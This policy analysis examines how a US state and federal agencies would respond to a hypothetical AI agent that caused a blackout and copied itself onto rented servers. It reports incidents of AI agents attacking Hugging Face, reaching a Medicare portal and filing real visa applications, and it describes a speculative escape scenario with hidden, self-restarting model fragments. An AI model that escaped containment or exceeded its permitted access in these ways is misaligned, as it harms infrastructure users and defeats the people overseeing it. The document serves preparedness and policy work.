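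Logistics and Supply Chain Management covers emergency power, fuel and basic goods. Trucks could move more easily than after an ice storm because the roads would be clear. Demand is a bigger worry. In November 2026, a series of technical failures and the rumors about them led many Americans to buy emergency supplies, although there had been no general blackout. WAMC's *Being a prepper once came with a stigma* (2026), an NPR report, describes a Costco in Utah with only a few boxes of generators left and an emergency radio that sold out on Amazon in two days. These details come from people who make videos about emergency supplies, but Walmart, Costco and Tractor Supply also reported rising sales of emergency goods, according to The Straits Times' *‘Doomsday prepping’ spikes in US as tech outages drive shopper paranoia* (2026).

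After a local ice storm, a state can buy generators from neighboring states. A frightening AI incident could lead households to buy up the generators in those states too, and the state would then have to compete with them. Deanne Criswell, a former head of FEMA, told NPR that general advice fails because "not everybody needs the same things". A state could therefore tell people with home oxygen machines to arrange backup power, and tell most other people that they don't need a generator.

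Infrastructure Systems is harder because an intruder can undo repairs. One of its targets calls for formal partnerships with cyber response teams to handle cascading effects, which would help. Manual operation is also useful, because an agent can't reopen a switch that has no connection to a network. In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distributors, and the companies restored service within hours by sending crews to operate substations by hand. Utilities can do this only if they still employ enough people who know how, and the invented state's 72-hour power target is a good reason to check whether they do.

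The argument is weakest for Economic Recovery. Its targets include an early assessment of economic problems and a return to normal within the time set by a recovery plan. After a storm, officials can start with a map of damaged property. In this incident, a payroll company with no property damage, 200 miles from the blackout, may have lost a week's work because the developer suspended its AI service. Officials would instead have to ask businesses which services they use. They also can't set a realistic deadline for recovery without knowing when the developer will resume the service.

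### Two conditions under which the argument fails

The all-hazards argument fails when the cause is still active and adapts to the response. It still holds for wildfires, which keep burning while crews work but don't adapt to what the crews do. The AI agent might adapt if it could read responders' plans, for example if a utility kept its repair schedule in an email account that the agent could open. Police preparing for a gunman already assume that the threat will react to them. People who plan fuel deliveries usually don't have to assume this, but in this case they would need to keep their schedules off any network the agent might have entered.

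The argument also fails when responders depend on the systems that someone has to shut off. When a storm damages responders' equipment, other states can usually lend replacements, but when a developer suspends an AI service nationally, those states lose it at the same time. Even without AI, a small failure can have wide effects. Watford reports in *Outages, alerts new fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories* that the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide on November 13, 2026, and blamed a contractor who was upgrading a router in Arkansas.

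A state may not know how much its own responders rely on AI. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that most emergency management agencies don't permit employees to use generative AI, but that experts think many state and local staff already do. An agency that officially uses no AI is unlikely to have a plan for when its staff can no longer use it.

A state should therefore keep its ordinary plans for the consequences and check each one against these two conditions. This might take an afternoon for shelters, but public warning and communications need more work.

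### Warning the public

#### Who sends the alert

FEMA's Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS) lets authorized federal, state, local, tribal and territorial officials send urgent messages over several channels, according to Hindustan Times' *JD Vance says ‘we don’t see a crisis coming down’*. HuffPost's *Conspiracy Theorists Are Freaking Out About A Text Message* quotes FEMA's 2023 figure of more than 1,700 state, local, tribal and territorial authorities using the system.

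In the scenario, the state's emergency management agency would send the alert. Any of the 14 affected counties with IPAWS access could send its own, so the state should agree on the wording with them first. The developer could not send an alert, so even if it knew about the agent on Saturday, it would have to persuade an official to warn the public.

#### Which channels work

FOX43's *No, the Oct. 4 emergency alert test won’t damage devices* (2023) describes how the main public alert channels work. The government sends Emergency Alert System messages to radio and television companies, which broadcast them. Selected cell towers send Wireless Emergency Alerts to every compatible phone in range. The FCC, which regulates communications, said in 2023 that about 83 percent of consumers' phones were compatible.

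| Channel | Who can receive it | Main weakness in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Alert System | Radio and television audiences | Homes without power need a battery or car radio |
| Wireless Emergency Alerts | People with compatible phones in the chosen area | Phones and cell towers may run out of power |
| NOAA Weather Radio | People with a suitable receiver | Many homes don't have one |
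| Commercial messaging services and social media | Subscribers and followers | The services may fail, and fake messages are easy to post |

No single channel would reach everyone in a blackout, so the state should use all of them. This takes time, because each channel has its own format. Phone alerts come in versions of 90 and 360 characters, according to PreventionWeb, which describes staff preparing messages for a dozen platforms at once. In a simulation it cites, the alert told people not to evacuate and to "Monitor EAS", but many people won't know that EAS means the Emergency Alert System.

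#### What people should do

A tornado warning tells people to take shelter. There is no equivalent for an AI agent on a utility's network, since residents can't do anything about it. Telling everyone to disconnect from the internet would cut them off from official updates and would not remove the agent. The alert should deal with the consequences instead:

> State Emergency Management: Power is out in 14 counties and may go out again after it returns. If your home is cold, call 211 to find a shelter. Never run a generator or grill indoors. In a medical emergency, call 911. Officials will not ask for passwords or money. The next update will be at 6 PM on local radio.

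This message is about 300 characters, so it fits the longer phone format. It doesn't mention AI because the cause doesn't change what people should do in the next few hours, although officials should explain the cause at a press briefing. The warning that power may fail again does depend on the cause, and a message copied from an ice storm plan would probably omit it.

Ending the alert is harder. *Are we safe yet?*, an experimental study of messages sent after alerts, notes that officials rarely know how long a hazard will last when they issue a warning, and rarely send a follow-up to say the hazard has passed. The state may never be able to say that the agent has gone, so it should promise updates at fixed times instead of an all-clear.

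### Trust, rumors and fake alerts

#### Alerts written by AI

Officials have good reasons to use AI to draft alerts. Emergency managers often write in jargon and leave out information, as Bittle explains, and a chatbot could quickly turn one message into several formats. But in October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an AI-generated graphic that wrongly showed where Hurricane Isaias might bring damaging winds. Inaccurate graphics can have serious effects. Grist's *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* cites a Department of Homeland Security study of a 2017 flood in California, in which an inaccurate map on Twitter caused an unnecessary mass evacuation.

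People may also trust an alert less if they know AI was involved. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* describes two online experiments with 599 people in China. Participants trusted government warnings more than AI warnings, and trust rose further when the two agreed. When the warnings conflicted, people tended to follow the higher-level one, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarizes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organizations were trusted less when they disclosed that they had used AI.

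However, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,601 Americans and found that the labels did not change how persuasive the messages were. The messages were about policy, not emergencies. The findings are also compatible, since a reader can think less of an author and still accept the argument.

None of these experiments tested a warning about an out-of-control AI system, where an AI label could look absurd or sinister. The state would be wise to have a named official check and approve each alert, and to avoid drafting alerts with any service from that system's developer.

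#### Asking a chatbot

Some people will ask a chatbot whether an alert is real. In July 2025, X's chatbot Grok wrongly told users that officials had canceled active tsunami alerts, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that* (2025).

*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) examines a similar problem in an assistant based on Claude. The test replayed 69 real weather alerts, along with cases that had no alert. When the model couldn't see the alerts, it gave false reassurance in 26 of the 69 cases (37.7 percent). It implied that conditions were calm, though it never denied that an alert existed. Instructing it to disclose what it couldn't see did not help, as the rate was then 44.9 percent.

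When the model had access to the alerts, it no longer gave false reassurance, but with a neutral prompt it raised some alarm in 87.5 percent of the cases without an alert. With the assistant's normal prompt, it made neither error. Fadurudeen also found that test messages could enter the system as real alerts. One person rated all the answers, and the cases were about weather, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. A state can't control what every chatbot has access to, so the practical step is to tell people which official website and radio stations to check.

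#### The "secret emergency" of November 2026

The rumors of November 2026 give a good idea of what officials would face. In September, FEMA had announced a test of the Emergency Alert System for November 17. Several of November's outages came just before it, and TikTok videos said a 90-day blackout would begin on the day of the test. One widely shared video used altered footage of President Trump in which he seemed to announce the blackout, and the account that posted it also promoted cryptocurrency.

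Watford's Stateline report quotes FEMA's response on Facebook that "there is no secret emergency happening here." The test lasted less than a minute and told people they didn't need to act, according to CNN's *‘This is only a test’* (2026). It ran only on radio and television, so it didn't show whether phone alerts would work.

These rumors may have been less influential than they seemed. Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist who studies conspiracy theories, warned Watford not to treat viral posts as proof that public beliefs had changed, because most such theories soon fade. The 2023 alert test had also prompted strange claims, and HuffPost found nearly 1,000 reposts of a video advising people to wrap their phones in foil.

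FEMA had a relatively easy task in 2026 because it could truthfully say there was no emergency. During an AI loss of control there would be one, and officials might not know its cause for hours or days. The Straits Times reported "little evidence so far" that rogue AI had caused the November outages. An honest official could have said the same on the first morning of the invented incident, even though the agent was responsible. If officials flatly denied AI involvement and later had to retract that, people would have less reason to believe the next alert. Officials should say which services have failed, what they don't yet know and when they will give an update.

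Fake official messages are a separate danger. Marc Pappas, president of the National Emergency Management Association, told Watford that misinformation sometimes appears to come from an emergency agency. Official channels can also carry false messages. In 2013, intruders broke into a Montana television station's alert equipment and broadcast a warning about zombies. Most viewers probably realized it was false, but a plausible evacuation order would be harder to recognize as fake, and an AI agent with an alert operator's password could send one through the real system.

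An agency can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve each alert from separate accounts. It can also post the same wording on its website and read it on local radio, so people can check the alert against both. The approval rule would slow urgent warnings a little, so the agency should practice it until it takes a minute or two.

### Communications between responders

Operational Communications is the ability of responders to communicate with each other and with affected communities "by any and all means available". Its targets include setting up shared voice and data links between federal, tribal, state and local responders, and restoring critical information networks, including those for sharing cybersecurity information. This wording fits AI loss of control well.

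However, its targets are written mainly for a broken network. In the scenario, the state's email might work normally while the agent reads it or sends messages from a real employee's account. Restoring service wouldn't solve this, so staff need another way to talk and a way to check who they are talking to.

Emergency planners often arrange communications in four layers, called primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. For the invented state, these could be:

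- Primary: email and online meetings.
- Alternate: phone calls to numbers on a printed list.
- Contingency: the state's public safety radio system and satellite phones.
- Emergency: amateur radio operators and messengers who drive between offices.

The layers are useful only if they fail independently. An office phone that runs over the same network as email is not an alternative to it, even if the plan lists them separately. The state should identify which accounts, power supplies and companies each layer depends on, and test each layer with the others switched off.

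In an ordinary outage, responders switch to the next layer of communications when the current one stops working, but in an AI incident they should switch as soon as they suspect that the agent has access to it. Because AI can imitate voices, a familiar voice on the phone is not enough to verify an important instruction. The recipient can hang up and call back on the printed number. This is slower but requires no new equipment, and a utility could do it before disconnecting a substation.

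### Continuity

The *National Preparedness Goal* makes continuity part of every core capability, so FEMA does not list it as one of the 32. The closest measure of continuity is a Planning target in the Protection mission area, which calls for plans to maintain operations and exercises to test those plans.

This arrangement makes sense because a shelter program and a police force need different backups. But it also lets a state report on all its capabilities without separately saying whether the agencies that provide them could keep working.

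Federal continuity guidance is more detailed. Federal Continuity Directive 1 (2017) required federal agencies to be ready to resume their most essential functions within 12 hours and sustain them for up to 30 days. FEMA's *Continuity Guidance Circular* (2018) gives similar advice to states and other organizations, but without the same mandatory deadlines. An organization identifies its essential functions, decides who can take over from absent leaders, and arranges backup sites, communications and records. It also plans how to transfer work to another organization (devolution) and how to return to normal (reconstitution).

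Some of these preparations would not help if a developer suspended an AI service. Moving staff to another building would be useless, since the service would be missing there too. Devolution would work only if the receiving organization didn't rely on the same developer. A state's continuity plan would therefore need several additions:

- A list of essential functions that use AI, including through contractors' software and employees' personal accounts.
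- A way to do each function without the service, and enough staff who have practiced it.
- Copies of important records, instructions and translation glossaries outside the service.
- A substitute service, if the office needs one, that uses a different developer's model and separate accounts.
- A named officer who can disconnect the service at any hour without waiting for the supplier.
- A procedure for reconnecting, including a review of any work the AI did after the incident began.

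For example, the office that translates emergency warnings has to help the state reach 80,000 people with limited English within two hours, so it can't wait for a new contract. It could prepare common warnings in several languages, with blanks for places and times. If five languages covered 90 percent of those people, human interpreters would still have to reach the remaining 8,000. The office could book interpreters in advance and arrange for local radio stations to broadcast their messages.

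The state doesn't need an expensive backup for all 11 offices. An office that uses AI to summarize meetings can go without it for a month, while a benefits office might have three days before a missed payment leaves people without food. Officials should give each office a deadline based on the harm from delay, then spend money first on those with the shortest deadlines.

### Would the Stafford Act apply?

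The Stafford Act is the main law under which the President sends federal disaster aid to states. It allows two kinds of declaration, and the difference between them matters for AI loss of control.

An emergency is any occasion, whatever the cause, on which the President decides that states need federal help to save lives, protect property or public health and safety, or reduce the threat of a catastrophe. A major disaster must be a natural catastrophe, such as a hurricane or earthquake, or "regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion". The President must also find that the damage is severe enough to justify major disaster aid.

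The invented blackout could clearly qualify as an emergency. In a close precedent, President George W. Bush declared an emergency for New York after the blackout of August 2003, which faulty alarm software helped to cause. The invented blackout would probably not qualify as a major disaster. In 2016, President Obama declared an emergency over lead in the water supply of Flint, Michigan, but his administration refused to declare a major disaster because the contamination did not fit the definition.

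This is also the main difficulty in the debate over cyber incidents. If an attack caused a fire at a substation, the fire could meet the definition "regardless of cause", but an attack that only switched the substation off would not, even if more people lost heat. A governor could argue that the cold was the natural catastrophe, but 15°F in January is ordinary winter weather in many states.

The pandemic showed that Presidents can interpret the Act broadly. The *Goal*, written in 2015, uses the response to an outbreak of infectious disease as an example of an operation under other laws. Yet in March 2020 President Trump declared a nationwide emergency for COVID-19, and within weeks he had approved major disaster declarations for all 50 states, although the Act's list of natural catastrophes doesn't mention disease. Supporters of a broader reading can cite this precedent, but it is weaker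 for AI because a virus is natural. Unless Congress changed the definition, a major disaster declaration for AI loss of control that involved no fire, flood or explosion would be open to serious legal doubt.

In 2021, Congress created a separate process for cyber incidents, in which the Secretary of Homeland Security can declare a "significant incident" and use a dedicated fund to help with the technical response. The fund could help pay for removing the agent from a utility's network, but it is not a substitute for disaster aid to households.

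An emergency declaration could cover immediate needs such as shelters and generators. The Act limits spending to $5 million per emergency unless the President decides that more is necessary and reports to Congress. Split among the state's 20,000 people in shelters, $5 million would be $250 each, or a little over $8 a day for 30 days. A major disaster declaration can offer much broader help, including unemployment assistance and money to repair public facilities.

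The governor should request an emergency declaration on the first day, based on the power outage, the cold and the state's need for help. The request doesn't have to prove that an AI system caused the blackout. If a fire or explosion follows, the governor can request a major disaster declaration for that damage. The state should assume in its budget that federal disaster aid won't replace the income of businesses that lost their AI service.

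## Functions that no agency owns

The invented state can shelter its residents under existing plans, but someone still has to stop the agent. The *National Preparedness Goal* describes functions without assigning each one to an agency. After a storm this rarely causes trouble, because everyone knows who repairs power lines and who opens shelters. In an AI loss of control, several necessary tasks would be unowned functions, meaning no body has both the duty and the means to perform them.

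### What a response has to include

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) give an early account of how the federal government might handle an AI emergency. They divide the work into detecting a threat, escalating it to senior officials and responding. In their loss-of-control scenario, a company uses an AI system to speed up AI research until its staff can no longer follow what the system is doing. They say that within 48 hours of the warning signs, the government should halt the system's development, secure its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and bring together experts in AI and national security. They don't name a law that would let officials order the halt.

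They warn that escalation could fail because a government staffer who hears that a system has dangerous capabilities might not know whom to tell, or might tell a senior official who doesn't see why it matters. They recommend a hotline with trained staff, which CISA, the FBI or Homeland Security could run as part of an existing hotline. They also want written triggers for emergency plans, and contact lists that include the companies that supply computing power. Some of their analysis relied on reporting rules in a Biden executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

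Somani and colleagues use similar stages: detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. They give developers much of the practical work, including writing and rehearsing escalation protocols and preparing containment measures that are "rapid and flexible". This makes sense while the developer can still reach its system, but in the invented incident the copies are on other companies' servers.

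Gruetzemacher separates containment from what he calls threat neutralization. Containment cuts off what an AI system needs to run, such as data centers, networks and power, while neutralization removes the system itself. He argues that nobody should relax containment until neutralization is complete, because the system could start again. In his example, a system hides pieces of its model on consumer devices, with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the model when restrictions ease. This scenario is speculative, and he concedes that a model split up this way would run slowly. But it shows why someone has to establish that the incident is over, even after the visible damage has stopped.

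He ranks incidents by how much infrastructure officials would have to restrict. Class 0 measures affect at most one data center, Class 1 measures restrict networks or whole cloud regions, and Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as power. Each step up needs approval from a higher level of government. The invented incident falls between Class 0 and Class 1, because five companies host the copies but technicians only need to stop particular accounts. He leaves detection and verification outside his framework, so his classes also don't help an official who is still working out what has happened.

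Taken together, the three frameworks imply eight functions. The table shows the closest existing match for each.

| Function | Nearest core capability | Nearest agency | Its legal authority | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive notice | Intelligence and Information Sharing | CISA or the FBI; in California, the Office of Emergency Services | Mostly voluntary reporting, plus a few state laws | One place to report, and a duty to warn the states at risk |
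| Judge severity | Situational Assessment | CISA, the FBI and the intelligence director's office | The federal cyber directive of 2016 | A threshold for AI incidents, and access to the developer's records |
| Declare an emergency | Operational Coordination | Governor, President or Secretary of Homeland Security | State emergency laws, the Stafford Act and the 2021 cyber law | A declaration that brings clear power over the AI system |
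| Order a system or its computing supply stopped | Interdiction and Disruption | None clearly; the Justice Department can go to court | Warrants and injunctions | An order that works within hours and needs no criminal suspect |
| Find and remove copies | Screening, Search, and Detection | FBI | Warrants for computers it can identify | A way to search for unknown copies across hosting companies |
| Confirm that the event is over | Situational Assessment | None; the federal cyber group can end its own work | The federal cyber directive of 2016 | A test for remaining copies, and someone independent to apply it |
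| Supply specialist teams | Cybersecurity | CISA | Technical help on request | Enough people, and experience with AI agents |
| Notify other countries | Intelligence and Information Sharing | State Department | General diplomatic powers | A rule on when to notify and what to say |

### Too many claimants, too few means

Several agencies could claim the job of receiving notice, and several could claim the job of declaring an emergency. On the Saturday when the agent copied itself, the developer could have called CISA, the FBI or the new White House task force on AI. The Justice Department has a separate task force, announced on November 5, 2026. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the department's prosecutors should notify this group, when it asks, before they open AI investigations or seek charges. The group is also the department's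 main contact with the White House task force. Its stated concern is misuse by foreign states, criminals and companies, so it may not clearly cover an agent that nobody is directing. With so many possible recipients, each could assume that another had warned the invented state.

Declarations are a smaller problem. The governor, the President and the Secretary of Homeland Security can each make one, which would release money, staff and some legal powers. Even all three declarations together would not stop the copies of the AI from running.

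Judging severity, finding copies and supplying specialists are each at least partly an agency's duty, but the agency responsible doesn't have enough means to do the job. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, divided work on the secure release of advanced models among the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the three are jointly responsible for a classified process for testing models. Those tests could help officials work out what an escaped model can do, but not what it has done since Saturday. For that, officials would need records from the developer, which has an obvious interest in a mild severity rating.

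The FBI has some experience removing unwanted software from other people's computers. In April 2021, a federal court in Texas let it delete malicious code that hackers had left on hundreds of private email servers. The FBI knew what the code looked like and which servers had it, and it removed only that code. An AI agent that rents new servers and changes its methods would be much harder to describe in a warrant.

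CISA would normally supply many of the specialists, but the Brennan Center says the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, said that CISA lacked "the bench strength" to help shape policy on the AI threat. The administration has since begun to reverse the cuts. Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) reports that CISA will hire 200 "mission-critical" staff and expects to add at least 400 more. If CISA had about 3,300 employees before the cuts, it lost about 1,100, so 600 new hires would replace a little over half of them. Because hardly anyone has dealt with an escaped AI agent, few of the new hires are likely to have that experience.

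The June order also created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where AI developers, infrastructure operators and federal agencies work together on vulnerabilities, according to CDO Magazine. It could help a utility fix the vulnerability that the agent used, but finding the agent's other copies is a separate task.

The remaining three functions have no clear owner. One is ordering a stop, which raises the hardest legal questions. Another is confirming that the event is over. Each hosting company can report that it has found no more copies on its own servers, but nobody is required to combine or check these reports. The people most likely to declare the event over would also be under pressure to do so early, since the developer wants to resume its service and the governor wants to close the shelters.

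The third function is notifying other countries. The State Department could do this, but no rule specifies when it should. For nuclear accidents, a 1986 treaty requires a country to notify others promptly if a radioactive release could cross its borders in a way that matters for their safety. No equivalent treaty exists for AI. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes eight criteria for officials to apply in sequence and tests them on real incidents. It recommends escalating early enough for other countries to help with containment. In the invented incident, that probably means notifying other governments while all known copies are still on American servers, since a sixth hosting company might be in Frankfurt.

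Six of the eight functions are unowned under the strict definition. For three of them, nobody has a clear duty, and for the other three, the responsible agency lacks the means.

### Hugging Face and Medicare

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 provide a rough test of the table. The first is the attack on Hugging Face. The main account of it is OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

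| Step | Who did it | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | OpenAI's agents, during a security test | July 11–13 |
| Detection and first announcement | Hugging Face | July 16 |
| Attribution | OpenAI | July 20 |
| Containment | OpenAI | From July 20 |
| Published investigations | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | August 26 |

Private companies detected, attributed, contained and announced the attack. OpenAI traced it to its own agents nine days after it started and a week after it ended. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

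The incident was manageable without a government agency in charge mainly because OpenAI was running the agents. It could shut down its own test without an order and didn't have to ask anyone else where the agents were. If the agents had moved to rented servers, OpenAI would have needed help from the hosting companies, and the gaps in agency responsibility shown in the table would have mattered.

Even so, some functions were missing. Hugging Face announced the breach four days before OpenAI identified the source, so anyone else the agents might have attacked had no developer to ask in the meantime. Independent findings on how the agents had behaved came 37 days after containment began. This was good work by industry standards, but a governor deciding whether to keep hospitals on paper records can't wait that long for findings.

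In the second, much quieter incident, an OpenAI agent gained access on June 18 to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that pays Australians' health and welfare benefits. OpenAI notified the government 12 weeks later, on September 10. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a Guardian report, puts the notice in "mid-September", so the delay may have been a few days longer. It also says that the agent reached data in three other systems and that OpenAI learned of the incident in August.

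If OpenAI found out on August 1, 44 days of the delay came before discovery and 40 came between discovery and notice. If it found out on August 31, the figures are 74 and 10. In either case, more than half of the delay came before discovery. A law requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay to between 47 and 77 days.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the privacy consequences as minor and said there was no indication that the agent had obtained citizens' personal data. The incident is still a serious warning, because the government apparently depended on the developer to tell it what had happened. The "receive notice" function in the table works only if someone knows there is something to report.

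### The reporting laws

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency management agency, the Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

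California's definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control counts when it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Theft of a model counts only if someone is hurt. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold. The developer therefore did not have to report an attack by about 700 agents on a major technology company.

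New York's RAISE Act will give developers a shorter deadline of 72 hours to report safety incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines: 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day deadline also applies if a model copies itself out of its developer's systems. GovAI says OpenAI notified EU authorities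 about Hugging Face, but adds that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

To apply these deadlines to the invented incident, suppose the developer discovered on Saturday that the agent had copied its model. Suppose also that each law covered the event, which is doubtful for California's.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Latest lawful report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 12 days after the blackout |
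| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Tuesday, the day of the blackout |
| EU code of practice | AI Office | 5 days | Thursday, 2 days after the blackout |

None of these rules would guarantee the utilities a warning before 5 a.m. on Tuesday. California's 24-hour rule might, if the developer realized on Saturday that lives were at risk, but by then the agent had only copied some files. The reports would go to Sacramento, Albany or Brussels, not to the utilities. California's office may share what it learns with the federal government, but SB 53 doesn't require it to call an emergency manager in another state.

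SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but it doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services respond to a report by ordering a developer or hosting company to shut down a model. The European Commission has more power, since it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Those measures would take a product off the market, but they wouldn't stop a copy on a rented server.

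Reporting laws are still worth having because an early report gives an emergency manager time to staff shelters and tell hospitals to print their records, even if nobody can stop the agent. Australia is working on its own version, though none of its proposals are law yet. Its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the OpenAI incident, including one to consider mandatory reporting, and on November 10 it announced plans for a regulator to enforce prompt reporting and independent evaluation. A parliamentary committee then published 46 recommendations, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee wants clear reporting deadlines and would stop regulators from penalizing companies based on certain information they must report, though regulators could still investigate independently. That seems a reasonable trade, because a company that fears a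 fine may spend its first day with lawyers instead of calling the hospital.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House task force is the most likely source of a federal answer. President Trump announced the task force on October 4, 2026, calling it the Super Intelligence Force after his preferred name for AI. It is meant to coordinate federal policy, including contacts with AI companies and critical infrastructure providers. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) describes two tasks directly relevant to the table: reviewing how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and failures, and recommending ways to improve the government's response, including under existing powers.

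The group has 120 days to report. Its report is due on February 1, 2027 if that period began with the announcement, or around mid-February if it began when the group first met in mid-October.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group. The other members named in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of the four comes from FEMA or its parent department, and the announcement gives FEMA no role.

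CISA is also part of Homeland Security, and officials have left it out of public discussion of the task force. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that experts worry the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The invented state's utilities already know their CISA contacts but probably don't know how to reach the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

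The task force's early work has focused on incident disclosure. Days after it formed, it said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Anthropic had just disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but that form failed to load and the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had not been compromised.

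At its first formal meeting, the group put Michael in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. The next day, the standards agency NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the group's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

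It isn't clear what law backs these instructions. On October 17, Clayton pointed to the visa incident as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, which suggests that disclosing "immediately" was not yet mandatory. According to MeriTalk, he also said that the government had told Anthropic to help the affected organizations and fix the problem. Such instructions can work with a cooperative company, and Anthropic had reported the episode itself.

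Clayton's general position is that a developer is responsible if its product breaks into a website. That determines who is to blame, and perhaps who pays, but not who acts when the developer accepts responsibility and still can't reach the copies, as in the invented incident.

In November, Trump removed Sean Cairncross as national cyber director and nominated Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him. Clayton is filling in, so for now he leads the intelligence community, the AI task force and the White House cyber office. This might make coordination easier for a few months, but he would be very busy in an emergency.

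*CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA has also issued internal guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and the agency's ability to respond. In late November, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a coordinated effort to modernize federal systems. Better defenses and more staff would help with several rows of the table, but these announcements don't name an official who can order a stop or declare an AI incident over.

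States may become responsible for more of the consequences. A council appointed by Trump proposed in May that states take on far more of disaster preparedness, response and recovery, according to CBS News' *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes major redesign of federal disaster response role*. Many of its proposals would need Congress to act. If they go ahead while a White House group without an emergency manager handles AI incidents, states will have more work to do without better access to the warnings.

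*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that calls for AI to become a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency. The proposal aims to protect models and data centers from cyberthreats, so it treats developers mainly as possible victims. The designation would give developers a regular federal contact, which would also be useful when a developer's own AI agent is the threat, but it wouldn't by itself give CISA the power to shut anything down.

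### Who could order a stop

In many cases nobody would need an order. Hosting companies generally reserve the right to suspend customers who break their rules, and five American companies would probably cooperate once the developer and the FBI explained the problem. Legal power matters when a company refuses or hesitates because it fears a lawsuit, or when the developer itself doesn't want to suspend a profitable service.

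Existing federal powers cover parts of this, none of them neatly:

- With a warrant, the FBI can seize or search servers used in a crime. A crime would be harder to establish once investigators had ruled out a human attacker.
- The Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy issue emergency orders to protect the grid, once the President declares a grid security emergency. For cyber incidents, the definition requires a "malicious act", and the orders go to the electricity industry, not to hosting companies.
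- The Communications Act lets the President close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war. It is uncertain whether a rented server counts as such a facility, and a failed software test is not a war.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies to threats that come wholly or largely from abroad. In the invented incident, the developer and all five hosting companies are American.

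A governor may have broader emergency powers and could use them to make a local data center disconnect a server. But those powers generally stop at the state line, and the copies are in other states. In the hypothetical incident, the most useful thing the state can do is disconnect its own systems and press federal officials to act on the rest.

The need for speed is the best argument for a clear federal power. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an AI system escapes when it is capable but still depends on a few identifiable computers. For the invented agent, that period was probably the weekend before the blackout. If officials spent that weekend looking for a legal basis to act, they would lose the easiest chance to stop the agent. A written order would also protect a hosting company that mistakenly suspends a paying customer.

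Clear powers can also restrain officials. If people were freezing in a blackout and the statutes were vague, a President would probably act anyway, using whichever statute his lawyers could interpret most broadly. Congress wrote the limits in those statutes for wars and foreign threats.

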